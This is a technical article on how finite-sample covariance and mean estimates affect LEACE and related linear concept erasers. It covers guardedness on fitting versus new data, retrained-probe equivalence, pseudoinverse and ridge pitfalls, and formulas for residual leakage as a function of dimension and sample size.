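# Shrinkage and Regularized Covariance Estimation in Whitening-Based Concept Erasers

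## How LEACE is fitted from a finite sample

Concept erasure removes one chosen piece of information from the vectors that a machine-learning model computes, while changing everything else in them as little as possible. A language model or image encoder turns each input into a list of d numbers, its *representation* (or embedding), where d is usually in the hundreds or thousands. A *concept label* z records some property of the input, such as the gender of the person a biography describes. To test whether representations carry the concept, researchers train a *linear probe*, a classifier that predicts z from a weighted sum of the d numbers plus a constant. An *eraser* is a function r that maps each representation x to a new one, r(x), from which a linear probe should learn nothing about z.

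*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, introduced least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), a widely used linear eraser. For a concept with two classes, LEACE needs the difference between the two class averages and the covariance matrix, which describes how the d numbers vary together. In practice, both are estimated from a finite sample. Covariance estimates from few samples are unreliable, and the standard remedies are shrinkage and ridge regularization, which pull the estimate towards something simpler. Whether these remedies help an eraser depends on which of its faults the covariance estimate causes.

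People nearly always apply erasers to inputs that were not used to fit them. A blog post by EleutherAI, which hosts LEACE's code, describes fitting the function on labelled data and then applying it to unlabelled points. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a custodian of medical images who wants to share embeddings instead of the images. The custodian fits an eraser once and runs every embedding through it before release. An attacker who knows the sensitive attribute for some of the released patients can train a probe on their embeddings and try it on the rest. Interpretability researchers erase a concept inside a model to see how much the model's behaviour depended on it. If some of the concept remains, the dependence can look weaker than it is.

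### Linear guardedness

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. The covariance matrix Σ contains the covariance of every pair of coordinates of x, and the *cross-covariance* Σ_xz contains the covariance of each coordinate of x with the label z. Here z is 0 or 1, p is the share of inputs with z = 1, and δ is the mean of x in class 1 minus its mean in class 0.

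A representation has *linear guardedness* with respect to z if no affine predictor (a weighted sum plus a constant) achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, under any convex loss, such as logistic loss or squared error. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the class means being equal, and to the cross-covariance between the representation and z being zero.

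One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. Within each class, the average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average prediction, and an affine function's average prediction is its value at the class mean. If the class means coincide, that value is the same for both classes, so the predictor does no better than a constant. The converse starts with a logistic probe that has zero weights and makes the best constant prediction. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is −Σ_xz, so if the cross-covariance is nonzero, changing the weights can reduce the loss. The identity Σ_xz = p(1−p)δ, which EleutherAI states as a lemma, links the last two conditions by showing that the cross-covariance is a scalar multiple of the mean difference δ.

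Guardedness applies only to linear classifiers and convex losses, so it does not cover nonlinear classifiers or the error rate, which is not convex. For example, suppose a one-dimensional representation takes the values −1, −1, −1 and 3 in one class and 0 four times in the other. Both class means are zero, so a logistic probe trained on these points returns a constant, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies seven of the eight correctly.

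### The formula

An affine eraser has the form r(x) = Px + b, with P a d × d matrix. It turns a mean difference δ into Pδ, so it guards the concept exactly when Pδ = 0. Very many matrices satisfy that. Among them LEACE picks the one with the smallest *edit size*, the mean squared distance between a representation before and after erasure, E‖r(x) − x‖². With μ for the overall mean of x, the solution is

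r(x) = x − W⁺ Π W (x − μ), where W = (Σ^{1/2})⁺.

The superscript ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the direction WΣ_xz. Read from right to left, the second term has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean and multiply by W. This is *whitening*: it rescales the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction and no two coordinates correlate.
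2. Project onto the single whitened direction that covaries with the label.
3. Multiply by W⁺ to return to the original coordinates.

LEACE then subtracts the result from x. The overall map is a projection, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The projection is generally oblique, meaning that it moves points to the target plane along a slanted line rather than by the shortest route.

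The edit that is smallest in ordinary Euclidean distance is also smallest in every other distance that comes from an inner product. Belrose and colleagues show this by solving for the output one coordinate at a time. For each coordinate, they find the closest linear function of x that is uncorrelated with z. Weighting some coordinates more heavily than others does not change these solutions.

For a binary concept the formula collapses to something much easier to read. The derivation needs only Σ_xz = p(1−p)δ and an invertible Σ. The whitened concept direction is then proportional to Σ^{-1/2}δ, and the projection onto it is

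Π = Σ^{-1/2}δ δᵀΣ^{-1/2} / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

Multiplying by Σ^{1/2} on the left and Σ^{-1/2} on the right cancels the first square root and squares the last. With hats for quantities computed from a sample,

r(x) = x − δ̂ · [δ̂ᵀΣ̂⁻¹(x − μ̂)] / [δ̂ᵀΣ̂⁻¹δ̂].

LEACE moves each point along the *removed direction* δ̂, which the eraser maps to zero. The *reading vector* Σ̂⁻¹δ̂ determines how far each point moves, and it is the only one of the two vectors that involves the covariance matrix. LEACE takes the dot product of the reading vector with x − μ̂, divides it by the constant in the denominator, and subtracts that many copies of δ̂ from x. Up to scale, the reading vector is also the weight vector of a linear probe fitted by least squares to the same data. LEACE therefore scores each input with that probe and subtracts the part of x that the score predicts linearly.

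### Mean Projection, the case without whitening

Replacing Σ̂ with the identity matrix makes the two vectors coincide. The result is *Mean Projection*, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* for removing gender from word embeddings. It projects orthogonally along the difference between the class means. Their version projects through the origin, while LEACE with an identity covariance projects around the sample mean. The outputs differ by a shift that is the same for every input, so it does not affect what a probe can learn.

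The same map has appeared under other names. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced Spectral Attribute Removal, which estimates the cross-covariance from n samples, computes its singular value decomposition, and projects out the directions that covary most with the label. For a binary concept, the only such direction is parallel to δ̂, so the full-rank version of the method is Mean Projection. *Steering* edits a running model by adding or subtracting a direction in its representations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering used for erasure is LEACE when the data have zero mean and identity covariance, which real representations seldom have.

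### A worked example

Take eight points in two dimensions, four per class, listed below with their images under both erasers.

| Class | x | LEACE | Mean Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 1 | (0, −2) | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) |
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 0 | (−2, −2) | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
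| 0 | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so δ̂ = (2, 0) and μ̂ = (0, 0). With sums divided by n = 8, each coordinate has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. The inverse of the covariance matrix Σ̂ has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 off it, so the reading vector Σ̂⁻¹δ̂ is (4/3, −2/3) and the denominator δ̂ᵀΣ̂⁻¹δ̂ is 8/3.

For the point (2, 2), the product with the reading vector is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Dividing by 8/3 gives one half, so LEACE subtracts half of δ̂ and moves the point to (1, 2). The same arithmetic for a general point gives r(x₁, x₂) = (x₂/2, x₂). LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second coordinate, which carries no information about the class. Mean Projection sets the first coordinate to zero. Both methods equalise the class means, but the edit size is 1.5 for LEACE and 2 for Mean Projection. An appendix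 to *LEACE* gives an example with a larger difference, in which the second coordinate is the sum of the first and the label, and the edit sizes are 1 and 2, respectively.

The eight points also show what goes wrong if one removes the reading vector instead of the mean difference. A least-squares probe trained on them has weights proportional to (2, −1). Projecting out that direction orthogonally leaves the class means differing by (0.4, 0.8), which a new probe can detect. *Null It Out* (2020), the paper behind iterative nullspace projection, acknowledges that other classifiers can often still recover the concept after one classifier's direction is projected out. Its method therefore repeatedly trains a new classifier and projects out its direction. Haghighatkhah and colleagues report that removing gender from word embeddings took 10 to 15 such rounds, compared with a single Mean Projection.

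### What the sample supplies

The binary formula contains three estimates, μ̂, δ̂ and Σ̂. An error in μ̂ does little harm because it shifts every output by the same amount along δ̂ and so cannot separate the classes. Errors in the other two matter more. δ̂ has d entries, and Σ̂ has d(d+1)/2 distinct entries, or 295,296 for the 768-dimensional embeddings that He and colleagues use.

The *dimension ratio* γ = d/n is the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting samples. It matters more than n alone because errors add up over coordinates. In whitened units, each coordinate of δ̂ has a mean squared error proportional to 1/n, so the total over d coordinates is proportional to d/n. He and colleagues use an order-of-magnitude argument to derive the same scaling for the mean difference that remains after a strong concept is erased.

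Published work covers a wide range of γ. Belrose and colleagues fitted erasers on 2²² tokens, about 4.2 million, for their language-model experiments. That many tokens would put γ near 0.001 even at d = 5,376, the largest representation in the experiments of *MANCE* (2026), a later paper on nonlinear erasure. However, neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026), Jin, Dong and colleagues fitted an iterative eraser to 1,024-dimensional image features with about 800 examples, so γ was about 1.3. Once γ reaches 1, the sample covariance has no inverse, and LEACE falls back on the pseudoinverse.

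How much a given error matters also depends on how far apart the classes are. The within-class covariance S is the covariance of x around its own class mean, assumed here to be the same in both classes. The *separation*, Δ² = δᵀS⁻¹δ, is the squared distance between the true class means in units of the true within-class covariance. If the eight points above were the whole population, S would have variances 1 and 2 and covariance 1, and Δ² would be 8. With Gaussian classes of equal size and that separation, the best linear classifier would be right about 92 per cent of the time.

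LEACE uses the total covariance Σ and not S, but for a binary concept the choice makes no difference. The two matrices satisfy Σ = S + p(1−p)δδᵀ, and inverting this shows that

Σ⁻¹δ = S⁻¹δ / (1 + p(1−p)Δ²).

The two reading vectors point in the same direction, and their difference in length cancels between the numerator and denominator of the eraser. The same algebra holds for the sample versions if the sample within-class covariance is invertible.

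The theorem behind the phrase "perfect linear concept erasure" in the LEACE paper's full title is exact for whatever distribution supplied the moments. That distribution is the population if the true means and covariances are used. With sample moments, the theorem is exact only for the distribution that puts weight 1/n on each fitting point. He and colleagues also note that guardedness holds on the fitting sample and does not automatically extend to unseen data. The *held-out guarantee* is the degree to which guardedness does extend.

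Suppose the eight points came from a population whose true mean difference is (2, 0.5), not (2, 0). With four points per class and a within-class variance of 2, the standard error of the second entry is 1, so an error of 0.5 is not unusual. The fitted eraser maps the true difference to (0.25, 0.5), so the class means still differ on new data after erasure, and a probe with enough of that data will detect the difference.

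*MANCE* describes the usual measure of leakage: train a probe on the erased representations, then score it on a test set. This measure can miss leakage if the probe trains on the same sample that fitted the eraser. The class means in the probe's training data are then exactly equal, so the gradient of its loss at zero weights is zero and it learns a constant. A constant scores exactly at chance on any test set, however much of the concept remains there. Jin et al. therefore treat a chance score obtained this way only as a check on the algebra. A real test needs separate data for fitting the eraser, training the probe and scoring it, and both Jin et al. and He et al. split their data this way.

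## Which guarantees depend on the covariance estimate

The covariance matrix enters the binary LEACE formula only through the reading vector. To see what a poor estimate can damage, replace Σ̂ with an arbitrary positive-definite matrix M, a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive. M could be a shrunken estimate, the true population covariance or a matrix unrelated to the data. The eraser becomes

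r_M(x) = x − δ̂ · [aᵀ(x − μ̂)] / [aᵀδ̂], with a = M⁻¹δ̂,

and its matrix part is P_M = I − δ̂aᵀ/(aᵀδ̂). Setting M = Σ̂ gives LEACE, and setting M = I gives Mean Projection. The algebra below needs no assumption about how the data are distributed.

Applying the matrix to the removed direction gives

P_M δ̂ = δ̂ − δ̂ · (aᵀδ̂)/(aᵀδ̂) = 0.

The only requirement is that the denominator δ̂ᵀM⁻¹δ̂ is not zero, and it is positive for every positive-definite M when the class means differ. The class means of the erased fitting sample are therefore equal, and linear guardedness holds on that sample however bad the covariance estimate is. The same is true with more than two classes, because the eraser's matrix, I − C(CᵀM⁻¹C)⁺CᵀM⁻¹, maps every column of the sample cross-covariance matrix C to zero.

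Choosing a positive-definite M amounts to choosing the reading vector a = M⁻¹δ̂, which can be any vector that has a positive dot product with δ̂. The erased points all satisfy aᵀ(r_M(x) − μ̂) = 0, so they lie in the plane through μ̂ perpendicular to a. For any such M, the eraser maps inputs that differ by a multiple of δ̂ to the same point.

### Retrained probes make the same predictions

Let P₁ and P₂ be two such matrices, built from the same δ̂ but from different choices of M. Their null space, the set of vectors that they map to zero, is the line along δ̂ in both cases. For any vector x, the difference x − P₂x is a multiple of δ̂, so P₁ maps it to zero. Hence P₁x = P₁P₂x for every x, and exchanging the roles of the two matrices gives the companion identity:

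P₁ = P₁P₂ and P₂ = P₂P₁.

The full erasers satisfy r₁(r₂(x)) = r₁(x). Running Mean Projection on the output of LEACE gives the same result as running it on the original data, and this also holds with the two methods swapped. Each erased dataset is an affine image of the other, so both contain the same information.

Now train an affine probe on the first erased dataset, with weights w and intercept b. Its score is wᵀr₁(x) + b. Substituting r₁(x) = μ̂ + P₁(r₂(x) − μ̂) turns this into an affine score on the second dataset, with weights P₁ᵀw and a different intercept. Every score function available on one dataset is therefore available on the other. Written in terms of the original input, the available functions are

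vᵀx + c, for every v with vᵀδ̂ = 0.

M does not appear in this description. The identity also holds for every vector x, including inputs not used to fit the eraser.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind. It introduces an eraser called SPLICE, which later work calls SPLINCE, that removes the concept while preserving the covariance between the representation and a second label, such as a person's profession. For a binary concept, SPLINCE is another choice of the reading vector a, which must be perpendicular to the covariance of x with the second label so that the subtraction does not change that covariance.

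Their theorem compares two projections, P₁ and P₂, that have the same null space but different ranges. Each is followed by a model that depends on its inputs and parameters only through their inner product, such as linear or logistic regression. If the loss has a unique minimizer and no regularization term, the two fitted models make identical predictions for every input. To prove this, they construct the map that sends P₁x to P₂x, show that it is linear and invertible between the two ranges, and use its inverse to convert one set of optimal weights into the other.

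The uniqueness condition matters most when the dimension ratio is large. Strict convexity in the predictions does not guarantee a unique solution when the probe has fewer training examples than dimensions, although Holsteg and colleagues associate uniqueness with strictly convex losses. Many weight vectors then fit the training data equally well but give different predictions on new inputs. Logistic regression on perfectly separable data has no minimizer. In these cases the result depends on the training algorithm. For example, gradient descent on squared error, started from zero, finds the solution with the smallest weights, and that solution changes with M. The set of available score functions does not change with M, so the best score that any linear probe could reach stays the same.

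Two experiments compare SPLINCE with LEACE under retraining. Holsteg and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise professors from short biographies, erased gender from its last layer and refitted the classifier with penalties of different strengths. The methods differed under strong penalties, but at the weakest penalty, 0.0001, the difference was indistinguishable from zero over three runs. On chest radiographs, He and colleagues found that retrained linear models differed by at most 0.009 between the two erasers in AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Both experiments changed the reading vector for a purpose other than shrinkage, but the theorem applies equally when shrinking the covariance changes it.

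Changing only the whitening matrix, whether through shrinkage or by using the true population covariance, therefore cannot reduce what an optimal linear attacker recovers. An attacker succeeds on new data when some v satisfies vᵀδ̂ = 0 but vᵀδ ≠ 0, which is possible whenever the estimated mean difference δ̂ points in a slightly different direction from the true difference δ. How much the attacker gains depends on the size of that error, which the next section covers. Erasers that also equalise the class covariances differ, because an error in the covariance estimate affects the quantity they are meant to remove.

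### A numerical check

Using the eight points from the worked example, we compare LEACE and Mean Projection with an eraser built from a badly wrong matrix, M_bad. M_bad has variances of 10 and 1 and a covariance of −3. It is positive-definite, and its reading vector is proportional to (1, 3).

| | LEACE | Mean Projection | M_bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased point | (x₂/2, x₂) | (0, x₂) | (−3x₂, x₂) |
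| Difference in class means, fitting sample | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Edit size | 1.5 | 2 | 26 |
| Difference in class means, new data | (0.25, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (−1.5, 0.5) |
| The same, in within-class standard deviations | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Frozen readout x₁ + x₂ at (2, 2), originally 4 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Smallest squared weight norm that recovers x₂ | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |

The new data come from the same population as before, with a true mean difference of (2, 0.5) and a within-class variance of 2 in the second coordinate. All three erasers discard the first coordinate and keep the second, so they all leave the same signal. M_bad makes the remaining mean difference about three times as long as it is after Mean Projection, but it stretches the within-class spread by the same factor. The raw length of the remaining mean difference is therefore a misleading measure of leakage for comparing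 erasers that use different whitening matrices.

### What the whitening matrix changes

The most direct effect is on edit size, because a reading vector that picks up irrelevant variation moves points unnecessarily. In the example, M_bad's edit is more than 17 times as large as LEACE's but removes no more of the concept.

A frozen readout's scores also depend on M. If the readout has weight vector w, its scores after two erasers differ by wᵀδ̂ times the difference between the amounts of δ̂ they subtract. The scores agree for every input only if the removed direction has no effect on the readout (wᵀδ̂ = 0) or the two reading vectors are parallel.

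Holsteg and colleagues measured this effect in Llama language models. They prompted the models with sentence openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had two scores, one for how strongly stereotype links it to men and one for how strongly its meaning does, as with "waiter" and "waitress". They erased the stereotype score from the last layer and left the output weights unchanged. This is a clean case of a frozen readout because they applied the eraser after the model's final normalization step, so the log-odds of "he" against "she" are a linear function of the erased vector.

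In Llama 2 7B before erasure, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59, and a one-unit rise in the factual score multiplied them by 15.71. Spectral Attribute Removal, which projects orthogonally, changed the stereotype factor to 0.80 and the factual factor to 5.90. LEACE changed them to 0.85 and 12.14, and SPLINCE to 0.79 and 24.27. The three stereotype factors are similar and fairly close to 1 (no effect), but the factual factors differ by up to a factor of four. SPLINCE also raised the factual effect well above its original value, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve behaviour.

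Refitting the readout removes most of such differences. On the full set of biographies, with 28 professions, Holsteg and colleagues report the following accuracies.

| Eraser | Frozen readout | Refitted readout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31% | 81.55% |
| Spectral Attribute Removal | 78.35% | 81.47% |
| LEACE | 81.07% | 81.62% |
| SPLINCE | 81.11% | 81.64% |

The refitted values have standard errors above one percentage point, so there may be small differences that they don't reveal. The frozen values have standard errors below 0.2 points, and the loss from orthogonal projection is clear. A better covariance estimate would make little difference here for users who plan to retrain the final layer, but it could affect accuracy by several points for those who cannot.

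Regularized probes fall between these cases. A penalty on the squared weights depends on how large the weights must be, and M affects that. Suppose a probe needs the score function vᵀx, with vᵀδ̂ = 0. On data erased with reading vector a, the weights that produce this function are v plus any multiple of a, and the smallest squared norm among them is

‖v‖² − (aᵀv)²/‖a‖².

For Mean Projection, a is δ̂, so the second term vanishes and the penalty is the full ‖v‖². With any other whitening matrix, the penalty for the same function is the same or smaller. In the numerical example, the penalty is 1 after Mean Projection, 0.8 after LEACE and 0.1 after M_bad. An attacker who uses a fixed penalty strength can therefore recover more of the remaining signal after erasure with a poor matrix, even though an unpenalized attacker does equally well on all three datasets.

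The same effect can change results on the task the representation is used for. In the professor experiment, Holsteg and colleagues varied how strongly profession and gender were associated, and tuned the penalty on validation data. When the two labels agreed for 90 per cent of the training biographies, LEACE kept 7 per cent of the squared length of the covariance with profession, and Spectral Attribute Removal kept 0.1 per cent. SPLINCE, which keeps all of it by design, gave higher accuracy on test data without that association. In theory, this advantage would vanish without the penalty.

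Later nonlinear layers with fixed weights are also affected, because they receive different inputs and cannot adjust to them. A retrained network whose first layer is linear can represent the same functions on both erased datasets, because that layer can incorporate the map between them, although training may reach different solutions. In the *LEACE* experiments, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several frozen language models. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with Spectral Attribute Removal. Whitening is probably the main reason for the gap, but other factors may contribute. Their version of Spectral Attribute Removal had no bias term, and editing one layer changes the data used to fit the next eraser, so the two methods may remove different directions after the first layer.

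Whitening also carries a risk in this setting, because an oblique projection, unlike an orthogonal one, can lengthen a centred vector. According to an appendix to *LEACE*, erasure at every layer made the representations of some models grow until the computation failed. The remedy was to replace P with αP + (1−α)Q, where Q is the orthogonal projection with the same null space, and to choose α so that the total variance does not exceed its original value. The mixture is also a projection with the same null space, because P = PQ and Q = QP. It therefore still maps δ̂ to zero, and the remedy changes nothing for an unregularized retrained probe.

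### When guardedness fails on the fitting sample

Exactness on the fitting sample relies on M being positive-definite and on the same matrix being used to whiten and to undo the whitening. A pseudoinverse can violate the first condition. It inverts the eigenvalues of Σ̂ that are above some cutoff and sets the rest to zero. Let K be the orthogonal projection onto the eigenvectors that it keeps. In the general formula, the term W⁺ΠW now maps δ̂ to Kδ̂, so the eraser leaves

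Pδ̂ = δ̂ − Kδ̂,

which is the part of the mean difference that lies in the discarded directions. A probe can detect it even on the fitting sample.

Discarding the eigenvalues of the total covariance Σ̂ that are exactly zero loses no class information in the fitting sample. If v is an eigenvector of Σ̂ with eigenvalue zero, then vᵀx has the same value for every fitting point, so the two class means agree along v and v is perpendicular to δ̂. LEACE therefore remains exact on its fitting sample even when there are more dimensions than samples. This argument fails for the within-class covariance, where a zero eigenvalue means only that vᵀx is constant within each class. The two constants may differ, in which case v separates the fitting classes perfectly. When the sample within-class covariance has no inverse, using its pseudoinverse in place of the total covariance's can therefore leave a direction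 that perfectly separates the classes unchanged.

Using the total covariance causes problems when a cutoff discards small but nonzero eigenvalues. In the eight-point example, Σ̂ has eigenvalue 3 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1). A cutoff of 1.5 discards the second, so the eraser removes (1, 1) instead of (2, 0), and the class means of the fitting sample still differ by (1, −1). Their squared separation in within-class units falls only from 8 to 4. Cutoffs used in practice are far smaller, and whether they matter depends on the tolerances in released software, which a later section examines.

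*Flooring* the eigenvalues avoids the problem by raising every eigenvalue below the cutoff to the cutoff, so M stays positive-definite and Pδ̂ = 0 holds exactly. With the same cutoff of 1.5, the floored eraser maps each point to (x₂/3, x₂). The class means coincide, and the edit size is 1.56, compared with 1.5 for LEACE. Ridge regularization also avoids the problem, because adding a positive constant to every eigenvalue keeps them all positive.

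Another repair is to use the truncated pseudoinverse only in the reading vector and subtract multiples of the full δ̂. This restores guardedness as long as δ̂ has some component in the retained directions, but it can require a large edit. In the example, the edit size rises to 6.

Holsteg and colleagues write LEACE's matrix as W⁺UUᵀW, where the columns of U span the directions perpendicular to the whitened concept direction. This equals I − W⁺ΠW when the covariance is invertible. When it is not, W⁺UUᵀW also maps to zero every direction that W discards, while I − W⁺ΠW leaves those directions unchanged. W⁺UUᵀW still guarantees guardedness on the fitting sample, even under truncation, but its null space is larger and it is no longer equivalent to Mean Projection on new data. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions and the profession experiment had 2,409 fitting prompts, so at least 1,688 directions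 had no variance in the sample, and W⁺UUᵀW would delete them from new inputs.

The second condition fails if someone regularizes the whitening step but forgets to change the step that undoes it. Suppose the whitening matrix is M^{−1/2} and the unwhitening matrix is Σ̂^{1/2}. The eraser then maps δ̂ to

δ̂ − Σ̂^{1/2}M^{−1/2}δ̂,

which is generally not zero. With M = Σ̂ + I in the eight-point example, the fitted class means still differ by about (0.43, −0.16). Using M^{1/2} for the return step makes the difference exactly zero again.

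## How much of the concept remains on new data

A linear attacker on erased data can only use scores of the form vᵀx + c with vᵀδ̂ = 0, where δ̂ is the estimated difference between the class means. Sampling error creates an angle between δ̂ and the true difference δ, and how far the scores can still separate the true class means depends on that angle.

### The leakage formula

Suppose that both classes are Gaussian with the same within-class covariance S, and that the fitting sample contains n₁ independent examples of class 1 and n₀ of class 0. Averaging n₁ points divides their covariance by n₁, so

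δ̂ = δ + ξ, where ξ has mean zero and covariance (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)S.

The calculation is simplest in within-class units, where every vector is multiplied by S^{-1/2}. Let D, D̂ and e be δ, δ̂ and ξ in these units. Each class then has variance 1 in every direction, the squared length of D is Δ², and the entries of e are independent with variance 1/n₁ + 1/n₀. The true S only sets the units, and the eraser does not need to know it.

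A score with weights w puts the class means wᵀD apart and has standard deviation ‖w‖ within each class. The best attacker maximizes (wᵀD)²/‖w‖² subject to wᵀD̂ = 0. The solution is the part of D perpendicular to D̂, and the squared separation that remains is

R = Δ² sin²θ,

where θ is the angle between D and D̂. In the earlier example with true difference (2, 0.5) and estimate (2, 0), Δ² is 6.25 and sin²θ is 0.02. R is therefore 0.125, and its square root is the 0.35 standard deviations that all three erasers left.

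To find the typical size of the angle, let e⊥ be the part of the error e perpendicular to D. The parallelogram with sides D and D̂ has the same area as the one with sides D and e, which gives

R = Δ²‖e⊥‖² / ‖D̂‖².

In high dimensions neither length varies much from sample to sample. With 768 dimensions, for instance, the squared length of e typically varies by about 5 per cent. Write ν = d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) for its average. The numerator's ‖e⊥‖² is then close to ν (strictly, d − 1 replaces d), and ‖D̂‖² is close to Δ² + ν. Hence

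R ≈ νΔ²/(Δ² + ν), or equivalently 1/R ≈ 1/Δ² + 1/ν.

For balanced classes, n₁ = n₀ = n/2 and ν = 4d/n = 4γ. The sample covariance does not appear in the formula.

A known result about classifiers confirms the formula. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) studies linear classification when d and n grow at a fixed ratio. It shows that, for balanced classes whose covariance is known to be the identity, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the best possible decision boundary tends to α/√(α² + γ), where α is half the distance between the class means. Substituting α = Δ/2 gives cos²θ = Δ²/(Δ² + 4γ), and therefore the same R. Its theorem for unequal class sizes contains d/n₁ + d/n₀, which is ν. The error rate behind this result dates from 1967, and later authors credit it either to Raudys or to unpublished work by Kolmogorov.

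On new data, a classifier that used δ̂ together with the true covariance would achieve a squared separation of Δ²cos²θ, and an eraser that removes δ̂ leaves a squared separation of Δ²sin²θ. These add up to Δ², so the eraser removes exactly as much squared separation as the classifier would achieve.

### Strong and weak concepts

When Δ² is much larger than ν, R is close to ν, which is 4d/n for balanced classes. Strengthening the concept further adds almost nothing to what remains, because the direction of a longer D is easier to estimate. When Δ² is much smaller than ν, R is close to Δ², and erasure removes little of the concept because δ̂ is mostly noise and the eraser deletes a nearly random direction.

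When the classes are equally common, the best linear classifier has accuracy Φ(√R/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table shows this accuracy for a strong concept (Δ = 4) and a weak one (Δ = 1), with balanced fitting samples.

| γ | Samples per dimension | Squared separation left, Δ = 4 | Best accuracy, Δ = 4 | Best accuracy, Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 16 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
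| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.39 | 62.3% | 60.5% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.040 | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0040 | 51.3% | 51.3% |

With one sample per dimension, erasure lowers an attacker's accuracy on the weak concept by less than two percentage points. With 100 or more samples per dimension, the two concepts leak almost equally.

Small fitting samples occur in practice. *C²U in RAG* (2026), which studies how to remove concepts from systems that retrieve documents for a language model, fits its LEACE baseline on 400 labelled rows per unit. For 768-dimensional embeddings, a common size, 400 balanced rows would give γ = 1.9. The formula would then give an attacker 87 per cent accuracy on a concept with Δ = 4.

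### How many samples a tight guarantee needs

For small γ, the attacker's advantage over chance is about 0.4√γ, so halving it takes four times as much data. The required sample size is n/d ≈ 0.16/(advantage)². Reducing the advantage to five percentage points takes about 64 samples per dimension. Reducing it to one percentage point takes about 1,600, or 1.2 million labelled examples for 768 dimensions and 6.5 million for 4,096. These counts assume that examples are independent, but neighbouring tokens are correlated.

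A rare class makes the requirement much harder to meet. Since 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ = 1/(np(1−p)), imbalance multiplies ν by 1/(4p(1−p)), which is about 25 when one example in a hundred belongs to class 1. Holding the advantage to one point on a test set with equal classes would then require about 40,000 samples per dimension, including 400 from the rare class. Extra examples of the common class soon help very little because ν cannot fall below d/n₁. Discarding common examples to balance the sample nearly doubles ν.

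Of the 19,237 chest radiographs that He and colleagues use, 1,423 show a chest tube. An eraser for tubes fitted on all 19,237 images in 768 dimensions would have ν = 0.58, compared with 0.16 if half the images showed a tube. He and colleagues also propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the class means separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, and they warn that the residual is larger in a subgroup with few positive cases. Only 170 of the 16,041 images without a collapsed lung show a tube, so ν within that subgroup would be about 4.6 even if all 16,041 were used for fitting.

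### An order-of-magnitude argument

In an appendix, He and colleagues reach the d/n scaling by a shorter route. With P̂ for the projection onto δ̂ in whitened coordinates, the population difference that survives erasure is

(I − P̂)δ = −(I − P̂)ξ,

because I − P̂ maps δ + ξ to zero. They then note that each coordinate of ξ has variance of about 1/(np(1−p)). When the concept is strong relative to the error, the squared length of the remainder is about (d−1)/(np(1−p)), whatever the value of δ. Apart from the difference between d − 1 and d, this is ν.

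Their identity holds for weak concepts too, but their estimate of the remainder's length does not. If the concept is weak, δ̂ points mostly along ξ, so projecting out δ̂ also removes most of ξ and leaves a much shorter remainder than ν suggests. Their formula for the attacker's AUROC, which amounts to Φ(√(ν/2)), is therefore too high for weak concepts. At γ = 1 with balanced classes, it gives 0.92 for every concept, while the full formula gives 0.90 for Δ = 4 and 0.74 for Δ = 1. For Δ = 1, the AUROC before erasure was only 0.76, so the shorter formula predicts a higher AUROC after erasure than before it.

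He and colleagues call their value a "rough upper reference", since a real attacker must estimate the remaining direction from data. The angle formula puts a size on that handicap. An attacker with m balanced training examples who already knows the within-class covariance achieves a squared separation of about

R²/(R + 4d/m).

If the attacker has as many examples as the eraser had and the concept is strong, this is about half of R. For the table's case of Δ = 4 and γ = 0.1, accuracy falls from 62.3 to 58.7 per cent. Having to estimate the covariance lowers accuracy further. An attacker with far more labels than the custodian gets close to R, so R is the safer figure to plan with.

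A synthetic test by Jin and colleagues gives a rough check of the formula. In 1,024 dimensions, with an attacker trained on 2,000 examples, the AUROC after Mean Projection fell from 0.881 when the eraser used 100 samples to 0.572 when it used 8,000. The formula with the attacker's handicap gives 0.93 and 0.58. Exact agreement would be surprising, because the simulated classes are not Gaussian along the concept direction and the logistic attacker did not know the covariance.

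### Changing the removed direction

Shrinking δ̂, the estimated difference between the class means, towards zero does not reduce leakage. James–Stein estimation, for example, lowers the mean squared error of a noisy mean estimate by multiplying it by a factor below 1. But δ̂ appears twice in both the numerator and the denominator of the binary eraser, so any such factor cancels. To reduce leakage, an estimator has to change the direction of δ̂, and finding a better direction requires information beyond the class means of the fitting sample.

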